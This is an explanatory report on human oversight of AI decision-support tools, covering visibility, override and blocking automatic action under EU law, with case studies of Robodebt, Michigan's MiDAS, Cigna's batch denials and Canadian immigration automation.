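# Human oversight of AI decision support: visibility, override and no automatic action, and what the law expects

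## AI decision support and the human decision-maker

Decision support is software whose output goes to a person who decides a case. The output can be a score, a flag on a file, a ranking of applicants or a recommendation, and it can come from a trained AI model or from hand-written rules. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises the EU institutions' own use of personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) classes such tools as partially automated systems, which help people analyse data, compare options and anticipate outcomes but do not make the final decision.

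Organisations use AI decision-support tools when making consequential decisions, meaning those with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as who gets a social benefit, a job, a loan or a treatment. The tools are attractive because an algorithm is fast, cheap to copy and consistent from one case to the next, while human decision-makers are slow, expensive and prone to treat like cases differently, as Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop*. But that consistency also means that a flaw in the tool will recur in every similar case.

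Designers of AI decision support commonly offer three safeguards. The first is visibility, which means the person deciding can see what the tool produced and why. The second is override, the power to replace the tool's output with their own decision. The third is having no automatic trigger, which means no rule or code makes an output take effect without a human decision.

### One claim in five steps

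An invented example helps show where each safeguard acts, and later sections return to it. A benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month. Its tool recommends refusing 1,000 of them, and 100 of those recommendations are wrong because the claimants are entitled to the money. Nobody in the office knows in advance which 100 are wrong. The example sets no figure for mistakes among the other 9,000 claims.

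A single claim passes through five steps.

1. Data go in: the claimant's form, and perhaps tax or payroll records.
2. The tool produces an output, here a recommendation to refuse.
3. The office's software displays the output to a caseworker.
4. The caseworker decides the claim.
5. The decision takes effect. A refusal letter goes out and no payment follows.

Engineers have long divided automated work in a similar way. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. The chain above lists display as a separate step because a good analysis can still reach the caseworker as a single red word on a screen.

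Visibility applies at the third step, where the display determines what information the caseworker has. Override applies at the fourth. The rule against automatic triggers blocks the direct route from the second step to the fifth, so an output can reach the claimant only through a person. Each safeguard depends on the others. A caseworker who may overrule the tool but sees only the word "refuse" has no grounds for doing so. If the software has already refused the claim, even a full explanation comes too late for the caseworker to prevent the refusal.

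Visibility, override and the absence of automatic action do not change what the tool does before the caseworker opens the file. By then it has already weighted some data over others and drawn inferences from them, and the EDPS warns that its output therefore reflects a series of earlier automated choices.

### Reviewers, overseers, providers and deployers

The caseworker in the example is the reviewer, who receives the tool's output and decides the individual case. The overseer monitors the tool itself, though one person can hold both roles. The EU's AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, requires oversight for high-risk systems, the categories of AI system that must meet its full requirements. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

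*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital tool that searches head scans for bleeding and gives a probability for each. The radiologist or emergency doctor who reads the scan and makes the diagnosis belongs to what the paper calls the task layer. A senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for a decline in the tool's accuracy belong to the oversight layer. In the benefits office, an overseer might review a month of refusals, find that the tool makes mistakes with self-employed claimants, and have it withdrawn for them. A caseworker looking at one file at a time could easily miss the pattern.

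The system these people use usually involves two organisations, a provider and a deployer. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the provider develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. If the benefits office buys its tool from a software company, the company is the provider and the office is the deployer. If the office commissions a tool and puts it into service under its own name, it is both. This split affects the safeguards because the provider typically designs the screen and the override function, while the deployer sets the caseload, training and targets that determine whether anybody uses them.

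### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on automation often describe people as "in" or "on" the loop. A person is in the loop if no decision takes effect until they act, and on the loop if they monitor the process and can intervene. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a more distant position, "over the loop", for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance.

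*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the loose metaphor of a human "in the loop" with a test of whether the process would still produce a decision without the person. If it would not, the person is in the loop. If the process would carry on by default, the person is on the loop, able to redirect it but not needed for it to run. A compulsory sign-off puts the person in the loop, however routine it has become.

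A computer may act only if a human approves, or it may act unless a human vetoes the action within a limited time. The automation scale of Parasuraman and colleagues puts these arrangements on adjacent levels, but Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between them. Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office is ill for a fortnight and nobody covers for her. If every refusal needs her approval, her claims wait, but if refusals go out after five days unless she objects, claimants lose their money while she is away.

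Requiring a person to approve each decision (control in the loop) does not always protect people better than having a person monitor the system and intervene when needed (control on the loop). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates control in the loop as the strongest form but also the slowest, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when there are many cases. Control on the loop is more efficient but depends on vigilance, which fades. Baum and Laux argue that a person who must approve every case and does so without judgment is in the loop but provides no oversight, and that a well-prepared monitor outside the process may do more good. They also see a problem when one person holds both roles, because someone who has to keep a process running finds it harder to view it critically. Where nobody else is available, they recommend a second, independent layer of oversight higher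 in the organisation.

### What the person is there to do

Crootof and colleagues identify nine reasons why lawmakers put people into automated processes, and complain that lawmakers seldom state which one they have in mind. They argue that without a stated reason, nobody can tell whether the person is useful.

The most obvious reason to involve a human is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to find benefit fraud. Without human involvement, MIDAS flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check, charged those who failed to answer, and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found an error rate of 93%. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% of the fraud findings were still wrong. Human review may not explain the whole difference, since the cases that reached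 a reviewer may have differed from the rest, and 44% is still a high error rate. Michigan nonetheless settled a class action by promising to involve a person in every fraud determination, and policymakers often respond to such failures this way.

A person can also weigh what the tool's data leave out, since an output that is sound for most people in the same position may be wrong for one of them. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that a blood transfusion is available if needed. The estimate does not hold for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, but a doctor who knows the patient can adjust it. France's data protection authority, CNIL (2024), argues more broadly that some decisions, including those of the courts, depend on social context, ethics and long-term consequences as well as likelihoods, and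 that an algorithm should at most advise on them. But if caseworkers adjust every claim to its circumstances, the office loses the consistency it bought the tool to provide.

A reviewer who has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision can fairly be held responsible for it, as can a doctor who consults diagnostic software and then chooses a treatment. A reviewer who lacks these may still be blamed. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone" because, like the front of a car, they absorb the impact of a failure, protecting the technology and the reputation of those who built or bought it. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) similarly argues that government oversight rules move accountability from the agency leaders who shape a system to frontline staff who have little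 power over it.

The remaining aim, treating the person affected with respect, is the most contested of the four. On the strong view, a machine that makes an important decision about someone reduces that person to a data record, however accurate the result, and only a human decision-maker can avoid the insult. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called this view "neo-Luddite". Crootof and colleagues find a more modest argument more palatable. It holds that reviewers show respect by listening to the claimant's account, considering individual circumstances and giving reasons that the claimant can contest, so a human reviewer who does none of this adds no dignity to the process.

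These aims can call for different designs. To correct errors, a reviewer needs the power to change the result. To explain a decision to the person affected, as Crootof and colleagues note, the reviewer needs insight into how the tool reached it, but not necessarily the power to change it. Someone who is there only to take the blame needs neither. If the benefits office cared only about errors, it might have its caseworkers concentrate on the most doubtful refusals and check the others only briefly. An office that thought every refused claimant was owed a hearing would have to spread the same hours over all 1,000, and would probably catch fewer of the 100 mistakes per hour. A country might even accept less accuracy, keeping judges in charge of sentencing although an algorithm predicted reoffending better, because defendants are owed reasons from another person.

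Some other reasons on the list are less flattering, such as protecting jobs or showing that somebody has done something about automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people in automated processes now serve mainly to show this. They also cite research in which decisions seemed less legitimate as AI's role grew, although the origin of the data mattered far more. If so, a human name on a refusal letter could make the decision more acceptable without making it more correct.

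### Agreement and influence

All four aims assume that the reviewer contributes something of their own. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants, puts that in doubt. Experiments have found it among trained professionals as well as lay people. The AI Act's oversight rules, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, mention automation bias explicitly, particularly for tools that inform human decisions.

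In 2017, police in Durham, in north-east England, introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision between custody and rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool, and observers feared that it was in effect making the decisions. Frequent agreement alone does not prove this, since people should often agree with a good tool. The officers' reasons for agreeing matter. If a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS treats the process as equivalent to an automated one and borrows the term "quasi-automation" for it. Staff may also follow a tool because they fear the consequences of overruling it and being wrong.

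EU guidelines on data protection law, quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), warn organisations against fabricating human involvement. Under these guidelines, if staff routinely apply automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated, meaning that it lacks meaningful human involvement. An EDPS checklist (2026) adds that how well oversight works depends heavily on how an organisation designs and implements it.

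A caseworker in the benefits office who signs all 1,000 refusals without reading them will be right 900 times and will wrongly refuse 100 people, each of whom will get a letter with a human name on it. Her files will look much like those of a colleague who studied every claim and agreed with every refusal. This raises the question of what a person must do, beyond signing, for a decision to count as human.

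## Keeping advice from turning into automatic action

Software should not be able to turn a recommendation into a refusal letter without a person's sign-off. Even a caseworker who signs refusals without reading them has the chance to stop each one, but nobody has that chance if the software issues them automatically. This safeguard is the most mechanical of the three because it depends more on code and access rights than on anyone's attention. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on a tool for allocating humanitarian aid, adopts a simple version of this rule, in which the tool may line up cases for a person to review but may never turn anyone down by itself.

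### Building the gate

The strongest protection is to give the tool no means of acting. In the benefits office, the tool's account could read claimants' data and write recommendations to its own table, but would have no permission to change a claim's status, issue a letter or instruct the payment system. A programming error could then produce bad advice but could not make the tool refuse a claim. Switching off a "refuse automatically" setting while leaving those permissions in place is weaker protection, because somebody can switch the setting back on.

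The gate is the point where the software that carries out the caseworker's decision stops until a named person decides the claim. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), separates the ability to start an operation from the authority to approve it. Under that principle, the tool may start a refusal, but only a caseworker may approve it. Some gates need two people, as the AI Act generally requires before anyone acts on a match from remote biometric identification.

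A gate should also log who decided, when, and on which claim. *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan on the state's MiDAS system, shows why. MiDAS showed a name beside each stage of a case, or the word "batch" if the software had moved the case forward itself. An agency witness believed that an examiner had made the fraud findings against one claimant, Kristen Mendyk, but the log showed "batch" beside each change of stage. The changes had happened within seconds of one another, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

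Designers must also decide what happens if nobody acts in time. In the UPA design, an unanswered request ends the action or puts it on hold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an engineering handbook, adds the option of proceeding with a "safe default". A safe default is hard to define in a benefits office. Doing nothing keeps payments running for a claimant who already receives the benefit, but it leaves a first-time applicant without money. After three months, a claim on hold feels much like a refusal. A missed deadline should therefore never produce a refusal, but should move the file to another caseworker or a supervisor. In urgent cases, it might also release a provisional payment.

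Protections can also lapse automatically when a deadline passes. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry into an automated debt-recovery programme, recommended that the benefits agency abolish any feature that lets a marker of a person's vulnerability expire automatically. Staff would have to contact the person before removing the marker.

The design of the decision form can bias the decision. If the form opens with the system's recommendation, such as "refuse", already selected, agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes several, so the caseworker should start from an empty field. Sign-off rules can have the same effect. CSG, a consulting firm that advised Michigan on MiDAS, proposed that examiners review the system's recommendations and need a manager's approval only if they departed from one. Managers who want to check decisions can instead check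 a sample that includes both decisions that follow the recommendation and decisions that depart from it.

Bulk approval is harder to rule out, because engineers have a good reason for it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face too many prompts start approving by reflex. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends presenting five file changes together, and considering automatic approval for any kind of action that users always approve. That is sensible for five edits to one person's document, but fifty refusals affect fifty people with different circumstances. An unbroken run of approvals may also mean that nobody is reading the cases, and removing the approval step would then make that failure permanent. The office should decide refusals one at a time and reduce fatigue by giving staff smaller caseloads.

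### How triggers come back

A gate controls only what the office's own software does. An output can still determine the outcome of a case through office rules, the order of a queue or another organisation's computer.

If a manager tells caseworkers to refuse every claim that scores above 80, the score in effect triggers the refusal, even though a caseworker presses the button and the gate records her name. The mandatory threshold in the child-welfare screening tool of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, raises the same concern. An audit of the software's permissions alone would miss the manager's instruction, so auditors also have to check office manuals and managers' emails. A rule that sends claims above 80 to a senior caseworker for a longer look is different, because the score then determines how much attention a claim gets, not its outcome.

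A flag can also do harm before any decision is made. Officially, a fraud flag only starts an investigation, but if payment stops during it, the claimant has already lost the money. Michigan Capitol Confidential, the news site of the Mackinac Center, a think tank, reports an audit finding that in December 2022 the state's unemployment agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments in nearly 80% of them. Many of those claims may have been fraudulent, but for the honest claimants, the investigation had the same effect as an indefinite refusal. A suspension is an adverse decision, so it needs its own human approval and a time limit after which payment resumes unless a person renews the hold.

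When cases are ranked, some can fail because nobody reaches them. An employer with 400 applicants and time to read 40 applications will probably read the top 40, and the other 360 people miss out even though nobody looked at their applications and no code rejected them. If unread applicants lose, the employer must either have someone open every file or accept that the ranking determines most of the outcomes. Going unread is not always bad for the person. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), an official Australian investigation, describes how the benefits agency used to find about 300,000 income discrepancies a year, rank them by risk, investigate roughly 20,000 and leave the remaining people alone.

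An output may also take effect in another organisation. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government pursued some Robodebt debts through private collection agencies. A collector who receives a name and a sum can't easily check how the sum was calculated. The EU's Court of Justice addressed a related problem in its SCHUFA judgment, holding that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

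The tool's lack of access to the payment system is no safeguard if the tool sends its advice to an AI agent that has access. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes extending Canada's rules to such chains. The Canadian directive on automated decisions requires a human to make the final decision at the two highest impact levels. Under the proposal, an agent that reached that final decision would have to escalate it to a person. The system would also check where the data came from each time an agent acted on them, even after they had left the institution that validated them. The general lesson for designers is to put the gate immediately before the step that affects the person, whichever program carries out that step.

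Software can also keep triggering automatic action after the law that justified it has changed. In 2022 Australia's parliament gave officials a choice over whether to cancel job seekers' payments for repeated failures to meet their obligations, and required them to consider the person's circumstances. Cancellation had previously been compulsory once certain conditions were met. The agencies did not update the software, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that 964 people then lost their payments automatically and unlawfully. Officials paused these cancellations in July 2024, but another 45 people later had their payments cancelled automatically under a related provision. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the responsible employment department, DEWR, promises compensation and the removal of automated steps where the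 law requires it.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was the press's name for a system that Australia's Department of Human Services launched in 2016 to recover overpaid benefits. It compared the income people had declared with the income employers had reported to the tax office. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues, describes the earlier manual process, in which a compliance officer handled every case the department investigated. The officer asked for payslips and, if none came, generally used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Officers could spread a year's earnings evenly over the period only after trying every other means.

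The new system sent letters automatically and left people to find and enter their own pay data, sometimes from six years back. When data was missing, the system routinely filled the gaps with averages, which had previously been a last resort.

Averaging annual income produces errors because Australia calculates benefits by the fortnight. A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings while on benefits. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 every fortnight she was out of work.

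The government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaging alone. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new settlement that includes A$475 million in compensation. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judge, Beach (2026), put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more. The government had raised them against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million.

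Before a discrepancy became a debt, someone should have decided whether an average was good enough evidence against the person, but no one did. The Royal Commission called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm, in a passage quoted in the Ombudsman's 2025 report. Requiring an officer to seek payslips or payroll records before raising a debt would probably have stopped many of the false debts. It would also have made the scheme impossible at its planned size. Glenn reports that the department expected about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, which would have taken nearly forty years at the old manual rate.

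Requiring an officer only to confirm the debt would have done much less. From July 2015, before the software went live, staff applied the same approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies, so people were already operating what was in effect a trigger. Checking the arithmetic would not have helped either. Glenn was satisfied in 2017 that the debts were accurate on the information the department held, but the problem was the information it had stopped trying to find.

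### Michigan's MiDAS

MiDAS automated more of the process than Robodebt did, from the first flag to collecting the money. It used hand-written rules, which the court record calls "logic trees". If a claimant did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the rules required a finding that she had deliberately misled the agency. Certain answers led to the same finding even if she said she had not meant to give false information, because MiDAS could not judge intent. The penalty was two to four times the overpayment.

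Having an examiner open the case in this process did little to protect the claimant when the agency later decided it. In May 2014 an examiner reviewed Patti Jo Cahoo's file and opened a fraud case. Cahoo did not answer the online questionnaire, and a year later the agency, using MiDAS, found that she had committed fraud because she had not responded. It charged her $34,475, including $28,380 in penalties. The agency's witness believed that examiners had also taken part in the finding, but he had not seen the screen that would have shown this.

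Michigan's unemployment agency reversed fraud findings more often in cases decided without staff involvement. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the final figures for 62,784 cases in which people had received a penalty and had not appealed. The agency reversed the fraud findings in 85% of the 40,195 cases that a computer program had resolved and in 44% of the 22,589 cases that the program had referred to an investigator. These rates are a better guide than the 93% that Crootof and colleagues cite, which matches an earlier review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

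As with the older figures, the gap may partly reflect which cases a person reviewed. In most of the reversed cases, claimants had received too much money but had not intended fraud. MiDAS could not assess intent, yet a finding of intent turned an overpayment into a penalty several times as large.

Requiring a person to approve each fraud finding would have helped, provided that person had information besides the logic trees, since staff could make findings by hand from those same trees. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim account of the cases with staff involvement, the agency traced 72% of the reversals to its practice of averaging wages over a quarter, much as Robodebt averaged them over longer periods. Another 15% happened because the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, which suggests that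 a telephone call before the finding would have prevented some of the errors.

The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015, though Michigan Public (2016) reported a lawyer's claim that they were continuing. *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) reports that the agency also agreed to keep delaying collection while an appeal was pending, which adds a second safeguard before claimants lose money. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people.

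### Cigna's batch denials

Many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At the insurer Cigna, a doctor signed every denial. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, obtained internal records of a Cigna system called PXDX, which compares each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna accepts it. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, former employees said, the system sent the claim to a doctor, who signed denials in batches without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

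Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Each doctor received a monthly scorecard showing how many such cases they had handled.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. The company says the system speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving correctly coded claims, and that no patient loses care, because the review happens after treatment. After it was sued, Cigna told CBS News that the complaint was "highly questionable", The Hospitalist reports. It says it uses the technology to verify the coding of low-cost procedures. The records do not show how many claims PXDX approved or what share of the denials were wrong. In one case that ProPublica followed, an outside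 reviewer overturned Cigna's refusal to pay for a $350 blood test seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

According to former employees, doctors signed the denials without deciding them, so another approval button would have changed nothing. Requiring a doctor to open the file and decide each claim separately would have made the review real, and might have made many of the denials too expensive to be worth issuing. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would mean refusing 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which involved a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. At that price, Cigna would have spent less by continuing to pay for the test.

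### Automating only the favourable outcome

Cigna's defence describes a design that many organisations now use openly, in which software approves straightforward cases and only a person can refuse one. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses it for visitors who ask to extend their stay. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, a tool approves eligibility in the most routine cases, using some rules that officers wrote and others that machine learning derived from past decisions. It sends the remaining cases to officers without refusing them or recommending refusal, and officers still carry out the security and criminal checks. IRCC's *Automation tools to improve processing for work permit extensions and PGWPs* describes the same limit on refusals for work permits, and IRCC's *Question Period Note*, a ministerial briefing, describes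 it for the department's models in general.

The main reason for this arrangement is that a mistaken adverse decision burdens the person it affects. Someone who wrongly loses a permit has to notice the error, understand it and fight it, while someone who wrongly receives one has no reason to complain. The harm in Robodebt, MiDAS and PXDX came from adverse decisions made with little or no human effort. Automatic approval also gives officers more time for difficult files.

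Critics reply that sending a file to an officer already influences how the officer reads it. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed argues that officers look for reasons to refuse a file once the system has flagged it as high-risk. She cites internal figures suggesting they spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application. Her argument is a practitioner's judgment, not a measured effect, and IRCC says officers approve most of the visitor cases the tool passes to them. But a high approval rate does not show that the refusals are sound. It is also hard for applicants to challenge the sorting, because the records available to them don't simply state whether it played a part.

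Automating only approvals also makes waiting times unequal. Rules learned from past files will tend to favour people who resemble earlier successful applicants, while everyone else waits for an officer. A wrong approval can also harm the claimant, who may face a debt later if the office tries to recover the overpayment, as Robodebt and MiDAS both set out to do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists sending money among the actions that should always wait for explicit approval, but a benefits office that automated only approvals would automate that action first.

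The design does not work where people compete for a fixed number of jobs or school places, because each automatic acceptance leaves one fewer place for everyone else. It suits benefits and permits better, since one person's approval does not cause another's refusal. Even there, the office needs to check a sample of the automatic approvals and tell staff that an unapproved file is only one the tool could not classify as routine.

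### What waiting for a person costs

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PXDX, defended it on cost grounds. Reviewing each rejection by hand, he said, would be an "administrative hassle" and require hiring many more medical directors. At five minutes each, reviewing the 300,000 claims would indeed have taken 25,000 hours instead of 100. But without that review, patients pay for wrong denials, and Cigna acknowledged in its own presentation on the nerve test that patients' out-of-pocket costs might rise.

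Delay can do as much damage as a bad decision. When a tool flags cases faster than people can clear them, a backlog may build up, as with Michigan's 800,000 open investigations. An office that requires human review without adding staff may reduce wrongful refusals but leave more claims unpaid, and many of the people waiting will be ones the tool would have judged correctly.

Sometimes waiting for a person is more dangerous than acting automatically. For example, a bank that detects a stolen card in use cannot wait until Monday to block the account. The UPA design requires human approval for *permanently* blocking a bank account, which leaves room for a short automatic hold. Automatic action is easiest to defend when an hour's delay would do more harm than a mistaken action, someone can fully undo the action, and a person reviews it soon. Stopping a benefit rarely meets these conditions, since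 a later back payment does not undo an eviction. An emergency payment might meet them, because the delay hurts the claimant more than an occasional wrong payment hurts the office.

### A gate for the benefits office

The benefits office's tool recommends 1,000 refusals a month. If caseworkers spend 15 minutes on each, the work takes 250 hours a month, less than the work of two full-time staff. At the pace of Cigna's doctors, it would take 20 minutes.

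The office can free the hours the refusals need by automatically approving routine claims among the other 9,000. At the same 15 minutes each, those 9,000 take 2,250 hours a month. If 6,000 of them are routine enough for automatic approval, the office frees 1,500 hours, six times what the refusals need. It should spend part of that time checking a random sample of the automatic approvals, since nobody yet knows how many mistakes the 9,000 contain.

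For the refusals, the tool has read-only access to claims. Each file opens separately, with the decision field blank. No letter goes out and the payment system does not act until a caseworker logs a decision. If no one logs a decision within ten working days, the file goes to a supervisor, and a claimant in urgent need receives a provisional payment. Benefits already in payment continue until someone decides to stop them. Managers neither set a score above which staff must refuse a claim nor rank caseworkers by the number of files they close. If the office later sends its decisions to a debt collector or an AI agent, it sends each one only after a caseworker has logged it.

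A caseworker would then see all 100 wrong recommendations before any claimant lost money. Whether she can tell them from the other 900 depends on what her screen shows.

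## What the reviewer has to be able to see

Suppose one of the 100 wrong recommendations concerns a former warehouse worker who claims a benefit in January. The income limit is €1,200 a month. She earned €3,000 a month until she lost her job at the end of June and has earned nothing since, so she is entitled to the benefit. The tool averages her income over the previous year, as Robodebt did. It divides €18,000 by twelve, gets €1,500 a month and recommends refusal.

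The caseworker could get that recommendation on either of two screens.

| | Bare score | Case view |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 83: refuse | 83% chance that current income is above €1,200 a month |
| Uncertainty | Nothing | Of past claims that scored 80 to 85, 17% were within the limit after all |
| Factors | Nothing | €18,000 taxable income last year ÷ 12 = €1,500 a month |
| Evidence | Nothing | Tax record; payslips for January to June; employer's letter ending the job on 30 June. Missing: bank statements since July |
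| Known weak spots | Nothing | Often wrong for self-employed people and when income changed during the year |
| Recent performance | Nothing | Staff checked 50 refusals last month and found 9 wrong; the usual number is 5 |
| Record kept | Name, time, decision | The same, plus everything on this screen, the tool's version and the caseworker's reasons |

A caseworker who sees only the score can agree with it or follow a hunch. If she has the case view, she can see in a minute or two that the sum ignores the date in the employer's letter. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) borrow the term "epistemic access" for having enough knowledge to recognise a problem, as she does with the case view. They treat both this access and the power to intervene as conditions of effective oversight.

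### Which errors each part reveals

A score of 83 could mean an 83% chance that the claimant earns too much, a place in the top fifth of this month's claims, or a close resemblance to claims the office refused in the past. The last is the riskiest, because a tool trained on old refusals will repeat the office's old mistakes. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, lists seven questions to ask about any AI tool, including what the model predicted and how its developers defined the label, the "right answer" it learned from. A caseworker who knows this can notice when the tool has predicted something other than what the law requires the caseworker to decide.

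She can use the tool's uncertainty to see where errors are likely. Suppose the tool's confidence averages 95% for 800 of its 1,000 refusals and 70% for the other 200, and that these figures are accurate. The first group then contains 40 mistakes and the second 60, so a fifth of the files hold more than half of the errors. The warehouse worker's claim is in that fifth. But the high-confidence refusals still include 40 mistakes, and the calculation fails if the percentages don't match how often the tool is right. They may not match for language models. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that the likelihood a model assigns to its words is not the probability that its conclusion is correct.

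Showing a doubtful recommendation can also do harm. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a randomised study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard, in which AI help did not improve accuracy on average and uncertain AI recommendations made performance worse. Rajpurkar proposed that AI read the cases where its confidence is high and that clinicians see its advice on the rest only when they are unsure themselves. A benefits office can't let AI handle high-confidence refusals alone, because that would remove the human decision, but it could withhold weak recommendations and give the caseworker only the documents.

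A list of factors can show that a conclusion rests on a bad reason. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and treated a priest's visit as a strong sign of imminent death. That may have worked well in the hospital that supplied the data, but it would mislead doctors wherever religious visits followed a different pattern. In the warehouse worker's case, the factor line shows the division by twelve but can't show the employer's letter, because the tool never used the letter.

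The caseworker needs to see the evidence itself, separate from anything the tool reports about it. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes an exercise in Lahore about a woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and antibodies that pointed to myasthenia gravis. The AI suggested a different disease, ALS, and cited an electromyogram, a test of muscle activity, that nobody had given the physicians. The researchers had planted this error. A physician could detect the invented test by checking the case notes, but not by reading the AI's argument more carefully.

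The screen should show the documents themselves rather than links to them, since people seldom follow links. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier question-answering study in which participants opened one or more of the sources only 22–28% of the time. The screen should also list any missing evidence. Under Robodebt the department had stopped looking for payslips, and a tidy display of the remaining evidence would have looked complete.

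Reviewers can make better use of limited time if they know where the AI tends to go wrong. In workshops that Faas and colleagues ran, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or just under 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred other approaches, such as using their understanding of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to find points it had awarded unjustly. A caseworker who had been warned about incomes that change during the year would know to check the dates on the payslips first.

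A tool can also get worse after the office has learned to rely on it, perhaps because the tax office changes how it reports income. Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* describes an algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals that predicts the chance of death and prompts doctors to discuss end-of-life wishes with cancer patients. A routine technical check, rather than a doctor, found that the algorithm had got worse. An overseer therefore has to check a sample and tell the caseworkers the result. If five errors in 50 are normal, nine or more would occur by chance in about one month in seventeen. Nine errors wouldn't prove that the tool had got worse, but they would justify checking another 50.

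The record comes too late to help with the current case, but it can reveal errors in how people and the tool work together, provided it keeps what the reviewer saw as well as what she decided. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, has a tool called AI Consult that comments on clinicians' notes during a visit. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts together with what the clinician then did. The panel rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases. It judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716, so at least 634 of those poor responses came after sound advice. Clinicians had fully followed the advice in only 195 cases. A log of final prescriptions alone would not have shown that the main problem was staff ignoring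 good advice or using only part of it.

### Explanations and wrong recommendations

Much of the case for visibility rests on the hope that people who can see a tool's reasoning will notice when it is flawed. The US Food and Drug Administration asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

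Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, their judgments were correct about 73% of the time. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model.

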